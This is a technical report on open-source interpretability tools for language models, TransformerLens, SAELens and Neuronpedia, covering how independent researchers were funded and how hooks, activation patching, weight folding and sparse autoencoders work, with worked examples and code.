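# Open research tools built by independently funded AI alignment researchers

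## Background: research inside language models, and grants to individuals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. The field is young, and much of it runs on free software. Individuals on small personal grants started several of its most widely used tools, and the three most important are TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia. TransformerLens is a Python library that loads an openly available language model and lets a researcher read, store and change the intermediate numbers it computes. SAELens is a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can browse, search and alter the internals of dozens of models without running them on their own computer.

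Researchers need these tools because no one writes down the procedure by which a language model translates a sentence or adds two numbers. Developers design a training process, which sets the model's parameters, often billions of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding such a procedure, which is to know enough about the mechanism to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end, such as controlling it more precisely. On the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, compared this work to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file.

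Mechanistic interpretability has a different aim from older interpretability work, though Sharkey and colleagues concede that people use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently. If a bank's network refuses a loan, the bank may want to know which facts about the applicant led to that decision, while a mechanistic researcher wants to know how the network handles loan applications in general. The answers can be strange. For example, one small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform, a method from signal processing, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

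### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, takes in text and scores every possible next token, or piece of text. Common words are one token each, while rarer words are split into several. Nanda's example is "nappies", which takes two.

The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied very heavily, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which works as a running total, with a separate total for each token. The text then passes through the model's layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer reads the running total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a block of neurons known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron). If $x$ is the stream for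 one token as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

and $x''$ enters the next layer. Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have written. Joseph Bloom, who wrote the first version of SAELens, gave this as his reason for studying the stream in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024): it holds the sum of all previous output in one place.

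Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and these weights add to one. It then writes $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ into the stream at $i$, where $v_j$ is information the head extracts from the stream at $j$. For example, a head at a pronoun might put most of its weight on the name the pronoun refers to, and so copy information about the name to the pronoun's position. The MLP works on each token separately.

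After the last layer, the model multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, around 50,000 for GPT-2. This produces the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials turns the scores into probabilities.

Any vector that the network computes at one point in this process is an activation: the stream between two layers, say, or the output of a single head. Reverse engineering a network means, for Sharkey and colleagues, splitting it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. All of this requires reading activations, usually over a great many inputs, and the testing often requires changing them too. Suppose one neuron fires whenever the text is in French. The model may use that neuron to carry on in French, or the neuron may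 merely accompany a decision that happens elsewhere. More reading will not settle the matter. Setting the neuron to zero in the middle of a run and watching the logits for French words goes a good deal further. (Real neurons are rarely so tidy. Most seem to respond to several unrelated things at once, which is why researchers train sparse autoencoders to find better units.)

Ordinary model software is built for uses such as running a chatbot, where a company wants the logits quickly and would rather free the memory that holds the intermediate activations. Hugging Face's library, the standard way to load an open model, could return the residual stream between layers on request. But to get one head's output, or to change an activation partway through a run, a researcher had to rewrite model code or attach hooks by hand. A hook is a function attached to a point in the network that can read or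 change the activation there while the model runs. These points had different names in different families of model.

When Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried independent research, he found excellent software for using or training models but "very little to dig into their internals", as he wrote in the documentation of TransformerLens. Anthropic had built a tool for this, Garcon, for its own researchers, and Nanda drew heavily on its interface when he wrote TransformerLens.

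He did not need a large budget because, by his account, many open problems in the field could be studied with a small model and an online notebook. Bloom estimated in 2024 that a twenty-hour training run for one sparse autoencoder might cost about ten dollars in computing, so the main expense was the researcher's time.

### How an individual comes to be paid

An independent researcher is funded by a grant made to them personally and holds no post at a laboratory, university or institute. These tools have a few main funders, most of them close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give.

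One source of grants to individuals was the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations that a few fund managers distribute to improve humanity's long-run prospects. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on the sixteen months from January 2022, lists 327 grants worth about twelve million dollars in total. Some went to organisations and events, but many supported individuals for a set period of work, such as six months on interpretability or a year on a theoretical agenda. A few paid only for a computer. Most grants to individuals were in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and a few exceeded a hundred thousand.

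The applicant proposed a budget. A fund manager compared it with what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry and, as a rule of thumb, aimed for about 70 per cent of that. The fund's chair and the director of its parent body reviewed the figure. The median response time was 29 days, and a little over a third of applications succeeded.

The grants came without health insurance, an office or operational support. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people should in general get 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to cover such costs, so a grant at 70 per cent of an industry salary was worth less than 70 per cent of an industry job. The fund also raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money grew scarcer, and by mid-2023 it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that still cleared the bar.

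Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, also pays individuals directly. It recommended a grant in the tens of thousands of dollars to Nanda for independent research on interpretability. Through its *Career development and transition funding*, people can apply at any time for money to cover graduate study, an unpaid internship, independent study or a change of career. Its grants to institutions are much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records about a million dollars over two years for one professor's work on interpreting language models.

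On Manifund, a grantmaking website, a donor delegates a budget to a single regrantor, who picks a project and publishes the reasons. The resulting grant is called a regrant. Manifund opened its programme with fourteen regrantors, expected most grants to take less than two weeks after a first conversation, and thought it was best suited to people and groups seeking $1,000 to $200,000. Its staff check that each grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the mission of the registered nonprofit that holds the money, but they do not judge the research again. This process is quick and gives the decision to someone who may know the field well, but a newcomer's income can depend on whether one well-placed person has noticed their work. Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is a regrantor. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* lists recent grants ranging from hundreds to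 tens of thousands of dollars.

MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, primarily offers mentorship. In 2022 it ran for eight weeks and paired newcomers with established alignment researchers. According to Bergal and colleagues, junior researchers had very few other chances to try the work at the time. Many participants later received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund for their own projects. Participants could also have a place at MATS while other funders covered their living costs. Bloom did his 2024 work on sparse autoencoders as a member of a MATS cohort, with money from Manifund's regrantors and donors and from Lightspeed Grants, another funder.

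These funding routes overlapped. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the fund helped to pay for MATS. An applicant whom one funder refused could apply to another, but the money often came from the same original source.

### Which tools count as independently built

This report includes a tool if the person who made its first usable version was living on a personal grant or working unpaid, whatever became of the tool afterwards. TransformerLens clearly qualifies because Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic and before joining DeepMind. It qualifies whether a grant or his own savings covered the first weeks of programming.

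Neuronpedia also qualifies, though a nonprofit later came to operate it. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). When Neuronpedia turned to serving researchers in early 2024, it had a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. By January 2025, Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) named Decode Research as the operator and Ashgro Inc. as its fiscal sponsor, which receives and administers donations for a project. Decode now raises money for SAELens as well, and Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its supporters. The site is therefore good evidence that one person can start such a tool, but with this support behind it, its recent growth is weaker evidence that one person can keep one going.

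SAELens raises a different doubt, because Bloom released the code behind it while in a programme where Nanda and Arthur Conmy, both of Google DeepMind, mentored him. SAELens still counts, because the grants supported Bloom's own work and no laboratory employed him to do it, but he had more help than the phrase "independent researcher" suggests. Advice from Anthropic made the training faster. An early description of the package, PyPI's *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, credits Callum McDougall with the code that displays what each learned direction responds to.

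EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, is the hardest case to classify. It began as an online group whose members trained and released open language models in their spare time, and it later became a nonprofit institute. Its early work was unpaid, so it technically meets the test. But many people shared the labour and companies lent the computing power, so we can learn little from it about individuals on small grants. Its releases are better treated as a comparison with another way of making research software, without a payroll or a single author.

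"Independent" here describes who paid the researcher, and an independent researcher can still borrow heavily from others' work. Nanda had Garcon as an example to work from, and Lin started with data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Any claim that individuals did what organisations could not has to account for how much the organisations had already supplied.

It is fairly easy to show that later interpretability and safety research used these tools, but harder to show how much it depended on them. A project may have a code dependency on TransformerLens, meaning that its code must load the library to run, yet its author might have lost only a week writing the hooks by hand without it. Another project might never have begun. The relevant quantity is counterfactual dependence, the extent to which work would have been delayed, changed or not done without the tool, and download counts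 do not measure it.

Laboratories had more engineers and more money than the individuals who built these tools, and at least one had a working tool in house. Funders did not necessarily support individuals because they saw advantages in independence. According to Bergal and colleagues, Thomas Larsen, who assessed an application from Bloom in early 2023 for an earlier project, thought that working at an organisation was generally more productive than independent research, and encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs. He recommended the grant partly because he thought it likely that no organisation would hire Bloom.

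## How TransformerLens works

PyTorch, the programming framework behind most open language models, has its own hooks, and a single measurement on one model requires little more than these. But they attach to whole layers, and much of what mechanistic researchers want to see happens inside a layer. Different models also use different names for the same parts. Nanda avoided both problems by rewriting the models' code.

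### One implementation for every model

When a researcher requests GPT-2 small, TransformerLens downloads the trained weights and loads them into its own transformer code, HookedTransformer. For a model from Meta's Llama family, it downloads that model's weights, rearranges them into the same format and loads them into HookedTransformer with different settings. The researcher's code can then treat the two models alike, and an analysis script for one will often run on the other after a one-line change.

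HookedTransformer has a hook point at nearly every intermediate value that a researcher might want. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook point is a module that passes its input on unchanged. All it adds is a name and a place to attach a function. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream as it leaves layer 5, and `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` holds the weights $A_{ij}$ that each head in that layer puts on each token. (Layers and heads count from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth.)

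TransformerLens uses PyTorch's own hooks, but they would not be enough alone. An attention layer normally discards its attention weights before it returns its output, so a function attached to the whole layer can't access them. Nanda could put a hook point directly after the step that computes the weights because the code was his own. He took the idea of hooking activations instead of layers from Garcon.

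The simplest use of hook points is to record every activation. The function `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns the logits and a cache that stores each activation by name. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda does this for a sentence of 33 tokens. The cache entry for layer 0's attention pattern is a 12 × 33 × 33 array, with one grid for each of the layer's twelve heads. Each row of a grid corresponds to the token that is attending, and each column to a token it may attend to. About half of each grid is empty because tokens in GPT-2 can't attend to later ones. The full cache may not fit in memory for a large model or a long text, so a researcher can choose which activations to save by name and stop the run as soon as the model has computed them.

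To change an activation, the researcher writes a function that takes the activation and returns a replacement of the same shape, then passes it to `run_with_hooks` with the name of a hook point. Nanda's first example sets the value vectors of head 8 in layer 0 to zero, so that the head has nothing to copy between tokens. The model's loss on the sentence rises from 3.999 to 5.453. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The increase means that the geometric mean of these probabilities fell to less than a quarter of its previous value. This head, one of 144 in GPT-2 small, evidently matters a great deal for this sentence, though the increase in loss alone doesn't show what the head does.

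A hook can also read an activation without changing it. Nanda uses this to look for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. If "Michael Jordan" appears near the start of an article, an induction head at a later "Michael" attends to the token that followed the earlier one, which helps the model predict "Jordan". To find these heads, he runs the model on ten sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated once. Knowing English can't help the model predict random tokens, yet its predictions go from terrible to very good at the halfway point. In the second half, an induction head should attend 49 tokens back, to the token after the previous copy of the current one. A hook on each layer's attention pattern therefore computes each head's average attention weight at that distance and stores only that average.

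A hook stays attached to the model until something removes it. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks at the end of the run, but if the researcher's function crashes halfway, a hook may stay attached. The next experiment then runs on an altered model, with no error message. Nanda advises anyone who starts to see strange results to call the function that clears every hook.

### Patching one name

Setting a head's output to zero is an imprecise test, because the later layers may never have received a zero there in training. Some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the lost information. Activation patching instead substitutes a value from another real run. Nanda attributes the technique to Kevin Meng and David Bau, and demonstrates it on two prompts that differ in one name. The clean prompt is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the corrupted prompt changes the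 second "Mary" to "John".

The clean prompt should continue with "John" and the corrupted one with "Mary". He measures the logit difference, which is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" after the last token. GPT-2 small gets 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. It therefore gives "John" about 72 times the probability of "Mary" on the clean prompt, and "Mary" about 15 times the probability of "John" on the corrupted one, so it can clearly do the task.

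The experiment then runs the corrupted prompt again and replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. If the model's answer swings back towards "John", that activation carried information about which name came second. In code, for the residual stream entering layer 6 at the position of the changed name, this takes only a few lines:

```python
_, clean = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompt)

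def patch(stream, hook):
    stream[:, 10, :] = clean[hook.name][:, 10, :]
    return stream

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_prompt,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_resid_pre", patch)])
```

The changed name has index 10 because the library puts a marker at the front of the text, at index 0. A score expresses how far the patch has restored the clean answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

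where each term is a logit difference. Take some numbers invented for easy arithmetic: the clean difference is 3, the corrupted difference is −3, and the patch brings it to 1.5. The score is $(1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75$, so the patch has restored three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 would mean that it had no effect.

We can work out some of the scores without running anything and use them to check the code. Before layer 0, the two runs differ only in the vector for the changed name. Patching that vector turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so the score must be exactly 1. Patching any token before the changed name must give exactly 0, because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations there are the same in both runs.

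Nanda repeats the patch for each of the twelve layers at each position, about two hundred short runs in all. Through the early layers, nearly all of the effect is at the changed name. Then heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information to the final token, where the model uses it to predict the next word. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this task, but the example shows how quickly the library lets someone narrow a question about a whole network down to a few layers.

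A score of 0.75 does not mean that an activation holds three quarters of the relevant information, because scores at different places need not add up to one, and a single score can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Patching also cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. For example, both prompts lead the model to predict a name, and whatever produces that prediction could be essential to the answer and still score 0. These scores also come from only one pair of prompts, and a claim about how the model handles such sentences in general needs many pairs.

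### What the library does to the weights

By default, HookedTransformer also changes a model's weights when it loads them. The changes are meant to make the weights easier to read, and they don't change the model's predictions, apart from rounding. They involve the rescaling that the earlier equations for a transformer layer left out.

Each time an attention layer or an MLP reads the residual stream in GPT-2, it first applies an operation known as LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from every entry and divides the result by the standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another learned number. Write $x$ for the vector after the division, $g$ for the learned multipliers and $b$ for the learned additions, so that LayerNorm's output is $g * x + b$, with $*$ for multiplication entry by entry. The next thing the model does is to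 multiply by a matrix $W$ and add a vector $c$. Multiplying entry by entry by $g$ is the same as multiplying by $\text{diag}(g)$, the matrix with $g$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

$$W(g * x + b) + c = W\,\text{diag}(g)\,x + Wb + c = (W\,\text{diag}(g))\,x + (Wb + c)$$

The library computes $W\,\text{diag}(g)$ and $Wb + c$ once, stores them in place of $W$ and $c$, and drops $g$ and $b$. This is folding. (The library's code treats vectors as rows, so its products run in the opposite order.)

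Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neuron has weights $W = (2, 1)$ on a stream of only two entries. The first entry seems to matter twice as much as the second. But if $g = (3, 0.5)$, the weights that act on $x$ are $(6, 0.5)$, and the first entry matters twelve times as much. With $b = (1, 0)$, $c = 4$ and $x = (1, -1)$, the neuron receives 11.5 both before and after folding. Folding does not change the model's behavior, but it keeps a researcher who reads the weights from being misled about how much each input matters.

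Centring relies on LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. Suppose an MLP writes a vector $v$ whose entries have mean $m$. This raises the mean of the residual stream by $m$, and the next LayerNorm removes that increase. So the MLP could have written $v$ with $m$ subtracted from every entry, and every later layer would have computed the same thing. HookedTransformer adjusts the weights of each part that writes to the stream so that the vectors it writes have mean zero. In GPT-2 small this removes one direction out of 768, the one in which all entries are equal. Centring helps when comparing parts of the model, because two heads might otherwise seem to write similar vectors only because both write a large mean, which has no effect on the rest of the model.

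The library also centres the final matrix, which turns the stream into logits. If the logits are $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ and we subtract the same number $m$ from all of them, the probability of token $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{\ell_i - m}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j - m}} = \frac{e^{-m}e^{\ell_i}}{e^{-m}\sum_j e^{\ell_j}} = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

which is what it was before. The logits themselves do change, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* points out, but the probabilities do not. This helps when a researcher wants to know how much one head raised the logit for "John". A head that raised every logit by 5 would have done nothing for "John" in particular, and after centring it no longer appears to. Logit differences, as in the patching example, are the same either way.

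By default, the library also moves constants out of the attention heads. Each head adds a fixed vector, called a bias, to the values it copies between tokens. Because the head's attention weights add up to one, the bias contributes the same amount whatever the head attends to. The library therefore combines these constant contributions from all the heads in a layer into a single bias for the layer.

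LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation is the one step that TransformerLens cannot fold into the model's weights, because it is not linear. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. The division also makes the effect of any one head depend on the size of everything else in the residual stream. The library's notes, *further comments*, recommend treating the divisor as a constant for most purposes, with more care when the circuit under study makes up a large fraction of the stream. Llama and many other recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that does not subtract the mean. Centring the stream would change what those models compute, so the library has to skip that step for them.

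As a result, a vector from the middle of HookedTransformer differs from the vector at the same place in the original model, even though both models make the same predictions. Anything trained on activations from one version of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, needs activations from the same version when it is used.

### The price of rewriting every model

Using a common implementation makes models convenient to analyse but laborious to add. A contributor had to find out how a new model's developers had arranged its attention, normalisation and treatment of word order, add any new features to HookedTransformer, and write code to convert the weights. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, which announced the new version, the new maintainer Bryce Meyer named missing models as one of the most common complaints among the users he had talked to. Many people did not know how to add a model, and he expected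 the problem to get worse as more models came out.

Version 2.0, which piwheels' *transformer-lens* dates to 30 May 2024, was mostly housekeeping and did not solve this. Meyer split a file of nearly 3,000 lines into separate parts and removed a recent feature for inserting sparse autoencoders into a model, directing its users to SAELens. He also promised that code for any 2.x version would keep working until version 3. Earlier releases had sometimes renamed things without notice, so an old project could break when its owner updated the library.

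When support for a model was slow to arrive, researchers at least knew it was missing and could use something else. Divergence from the original model was more worrying because it was harder to notice. If HookedTransformer handled some detail slightly wrongly, the model might still write fluent text, and the researcher would be studying a slightly different network from the one everyone else was using.

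Some models in TransformerLens were inaccurate, in some cases for months or longer. According to the changelog that Safety CLI reproduces, version 2.2.0, from July 2024, "greatly improves model accuracy across the board". According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0, from November 2024, made a number of models behave more like their Hugging Face versions. In 2025 TransformerLens corrected the way it encoded token positions in Llama models. These notes do not give the size of the errors, so readers cannot tell from them whether any published result was wrong. Meyer knew of the risk of such errors when he took over. The project's automatic tests covered the smaller models in each family, but even the smallest Llama model had seven billion parameters and was too big to test in the same way.

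As possible remedies, he suggested that the library could wrap the Hugging Face model instead of rewriting it, let outsiders publish support for new models as plugins, or assemble each model's configuration from shared pieces. He thought it very likely that none of these would be the eventual solution, but the library adopted wrapping nearly two years later. Clément Dumas's package nnterp also wraps the Hugging Face model. His paper *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* promotes nnterp as preserving the Hugging Face code, whereas TransformerLens rewrites it.

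### Version 3.0: wrapping the original

TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026. Its main new feature is TransformerBridge, which leaves the Hugging Face model in place and wraps it in a layer of names and hook points. Jonah Larson (2026) wrote in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding new models had been the biggest difficulty in versions 1 and 2, and presented the bridge as the solution.

The bridge depends on an adapter, which records where each part of a model is in the Hugging Face code. For example, GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`, and the adapters map both to `blocks`. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the library loads the model from Hugging Face, picks the adapter for its architecture, translates the settings into its own terms and registers the hook points. Some adapters must also split combined computations.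 GPT-2 computes the queries, keys and values for each attention head in a single multiplication. The head compares queries with keys to determine where to attend, and it copies the values. The adapter separates all three so that a researcher can hook each one.

A contributor now writes one adapter for each architecture, and it works for every model with that architecture. Because the wrapper contains the original model, a test can compare the two directly. Larson requires each new adapter to go through a suite of these tests.

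He reports that the bridge supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. These figures count different things. A model is one set of trained weights, such as GPT-2 small. An architecture is a design that many models can share, and a family is a group of models that a developer releases under one name. One family can include several architectures. Llama 4, for example, has one adapter for its text-only form and another for the form that also takes images. The figures therefore don't show that coverage doubled. The 9,000 is even harder to compare with earlier figures because a single adapter can add support for many similar models. One later adapter covers 154 machine translation models from Helsinki.

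The bridge no longer changes the weights when it loads a model. It does not fold LayerNorm, or centre the unembedding matrix or the weights that write to the residual stream. The activations are meant to match those of the Hugging Face model, as most people would expect, but an old script may now give different numbers without warning. A script that measures only probabilities or logit differences should be unaffected. For analyses that rely on the processed weights, such as splitting a logit into the contributions of separate heads, the recommended step is to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old processing and the old names.

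With HookedTransformer, a researcher can start a run partway through the model from a stored activation. The bridge can stop a run early but cannot start one partway through, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers. Version 3.0 also dropped several loading options, including one that set the maximum text length and one that spread a model over several graphics processors. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* listed both again by June 2026. HookedTransformer still works throughout version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it.

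Wrapping has not ended divergence either. The attention weights exist only in the middle of a layer, and that layer's code is no longer part of the bridge, so for many architectures the bridge recomputes the attention step itself. This brings back a small part of the old rewriting and its risk. GitCode's *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a mirror of the repository from September 2026, includes the developers' record of what went wrong. When they added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the recomputed attention used Llama's method of encoding positions, and the outputs differed from the original by up to 13.6 logits. By comparison, the whole gap between the clean and corrupted prompts in Nanda's example was about 7. They fixed this while adding the adapter. They also found that the bridge had been leaving on dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training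 and should be off afterwards. A model whose settings included dropout could therefore give different answers to the same prompt on two successive runs.

Development has moved quickly since April. Version 3.1.0 was available by the end of that month, according to DepScope's *transformer-lens*, and by June the TransformerLens project claimed more than fifty "architecture families", a phrase that doesn't distinguish between two of the terms above. Larson had said in April that he was building a tool to draft adapters with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The repository that GitCode mirrors includes a later batch of more than thirty adapters that credit Claude Fable 5 as co-author. Adding support was much slower when each architecture needed its own rewrite.

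TransformerLens can support an architecture without anyone having checked every model in it. For many of the adapters in that batch, the developers tested only a tiny model, sometimes one with random weights, and listed the full-sized models as awaiting a larger machine. Support for Mamba, an architecture without attention, is still experimental. Mamba has its own tests, but the general test suite is designed for transformers and does not yet cover it.

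## How SAELens and Neuronpedia work

TransformerLens gives researchers every activation in a model, but a neuron's value is hard to interpret when the neuron responds to several unrelated things, and a single entry of the residual stream is usually even harder to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network gives each concept its own direction instead of its own neuron, so it can represent more concepts than it has numbers to store them in.

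A residual stream with only two entries is enough to show the idea. Suppose a network has to keep track of three concepts, say French, cooking and sport, and spaces their directions evenly around a circle:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

All three concepts change the first entry, but the directions separate them. If a text is in French and the network represents this with strength 2, the stream is $2d_1 = (2, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only French. If the text is a French recipe, with both concepts at strength 1, the stream is $d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$, and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This identifies the right concepts but halves their strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once, and most sentences involve very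 few of the concepts a language model represents.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows a real model's directions in advance, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from a large sample of activations. The method descends from sparse coding, for which *Residual Stream Analysis with Multilayer SAEs* cites work from the 1990s. Anthropic brought SAEs to wide attention in interpretability with *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, Anthropic deliberately did that work on a toy model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

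For an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{enc}$ tests for one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The encoder subtracts a baseline vector, $b_{dec}$, from its input, and the decoder adds it back. The entries of $b_{enc}$ set how strongly the input must match each row of $W_{enc}$ before that feature turns on. In the two-entry example, the rows of $W_{enc}$ and the columns of $W_{dec}$ would both be $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, with all the biases at zero.

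Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over many activations. The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty rewards using little of each feature. Without the penalty, an autoencoder could do its job perfectly and be useless. It could devote one feature to the positive part of each entry of $x$ and another to the negative part. For GPT-2 small's 768 entries, 1,536 such features would copy every activation exactly and explain nothing. What researchers would really like to penalise is the number of active features, known as L0, but a count changes in jumps, so the usual training methods have no slope to follow. The sum of the strengths, known as L1, stands in for it.

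This substitute makes the autoencoder understate a feature's strength even when the feature's direction is correct. Suppose a single feature, with a direction of length one, should have strength $a$. The loss is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the strength comes out as 1.8. The penalty can also be lowered without changing the reconstruction, since doubling a column of $W_{dec}$ and halving the matching strength halves that feature's penalty. SAELens closes this loophole by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

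Later designs mostly change how the autoencoder keeps $f$ sparse. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is, which reduces the understatement. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ strongest features for each activation and need no penalty. BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit to the average over a batch, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and pass on anything above it at full strength. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from smaller, nested sets of their features, which pushes general concepts into the smallest set. Matching pursuit SAEs choose one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next. They can easily run 10 to 100 times slower than the others. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes and labels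 TopK, Gated and the original L1 design "legacy".

Bloom used the L1 design for GPT-2 small in early 2024. He trained twelve SAEs, one for the residual stream as it enters each layer. Each SAE has 24,576 features, according to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, which is 32 times the stream's 768 entries. Each of its two matrices holds $768 \times 24{,}576 = 18{,}874{,}368$ numbers, and the biases add 25,344, for a total of about 37.8 million parameters per SAE. The twelve SAEs together have about 453 million parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small.

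### Training an SAE

SAELens first runs a language model over a large body of text and collects activations at one hook point. Neighbouring tokens in a document produce similar activations, and training on them in order can hurt the result, so the library mixes them. According to the library's own description, the code fills a buffer, shuffles it, sends half of it to the trainer in batches, and refills the empty half. Bloom's buffer held about 500,000 tokens. A user can also save all the activations to disk beforehand, so that trying different settings doesn't require running the language model again. But the activations for 300 million tokens, the number Bloom used, would take up about 920 gigabytes, at 768 four-byte numbers per token.

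The user chooses the model, the hook point, the text, the number of features and the strength of the sparsity penalty. The last two are the hardest to get right. If the penalty is too strong, many features die, meaning that they stop turning on and so get no training signal to revive them. If it is too weak, some features turn on for more than one token in a hundred. These dense features greatly improve the reconstruction but rarely seem to mean anything. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom recalled that avoiding both problems at once had felt like an art form.

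Bloom initially credited three techniques with making his training much faster: starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually, starting $b_{dec}$ near the middle of the data, and using "ghost gradients", which push dead features towards whatever the autoencoder is failing to reconstruct. The day after he published, someone found an error in his ghost gradients code. Bloom ran more tests and concluded that the ghost gradients had not worked as intended. He had missed the fault because he had also cut the number of features, which reduces dead features anyway.

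His figures suggest another reason for caution about the speed-up. One run with about 50,000 features and a billion tokens took 20 hours, and a later run with 25,000 features and 300 million tokens took three. If training time grows in proportion to both, halving the features and using three tenths of the tokens would by themselves cut the time from 20 hours to three. So the techniques probably did not make each step faster. At best they let a smaller, shorter run reach a similar quality, which would still save time.

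Before this improvement, Bloom estimated that training one SAE for GPT-2 small would take 12 hours at $3 an hour, or $36, so twelve would cost about $430. His later estimate was lower, at about $10 for a 20-hour run, mainly because it assumed a graphics processor at around 50 cents an hour. He regarded the $430 as a lower bound, because a researcher has to try many settings and then analyse the results. He thought his computing budget of $10,000 a year was plausibly too small by a factor of two to five. Even so, an individual on a grant could afford this kind of work, at least for small models.

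### Putting an SAE inside a running model

A researcher can also load an SAE that someone else trained. The code below, adapted from SAELens' *Usage Guide*, loads one from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models. It then runs the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with feature 1,000 switched off.

```python
model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing(
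    "gemma-2-2b")
which = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical", which)
sae.use_error_term = True

def switch_off(f, hook):
    f[:, :, 1000] = 0
    return f

point = "blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post"
logits = model.run_with_hooks_with_saes(
    prompt, saes=[sae], fwd_hooks=[(point, switch_off)])
```

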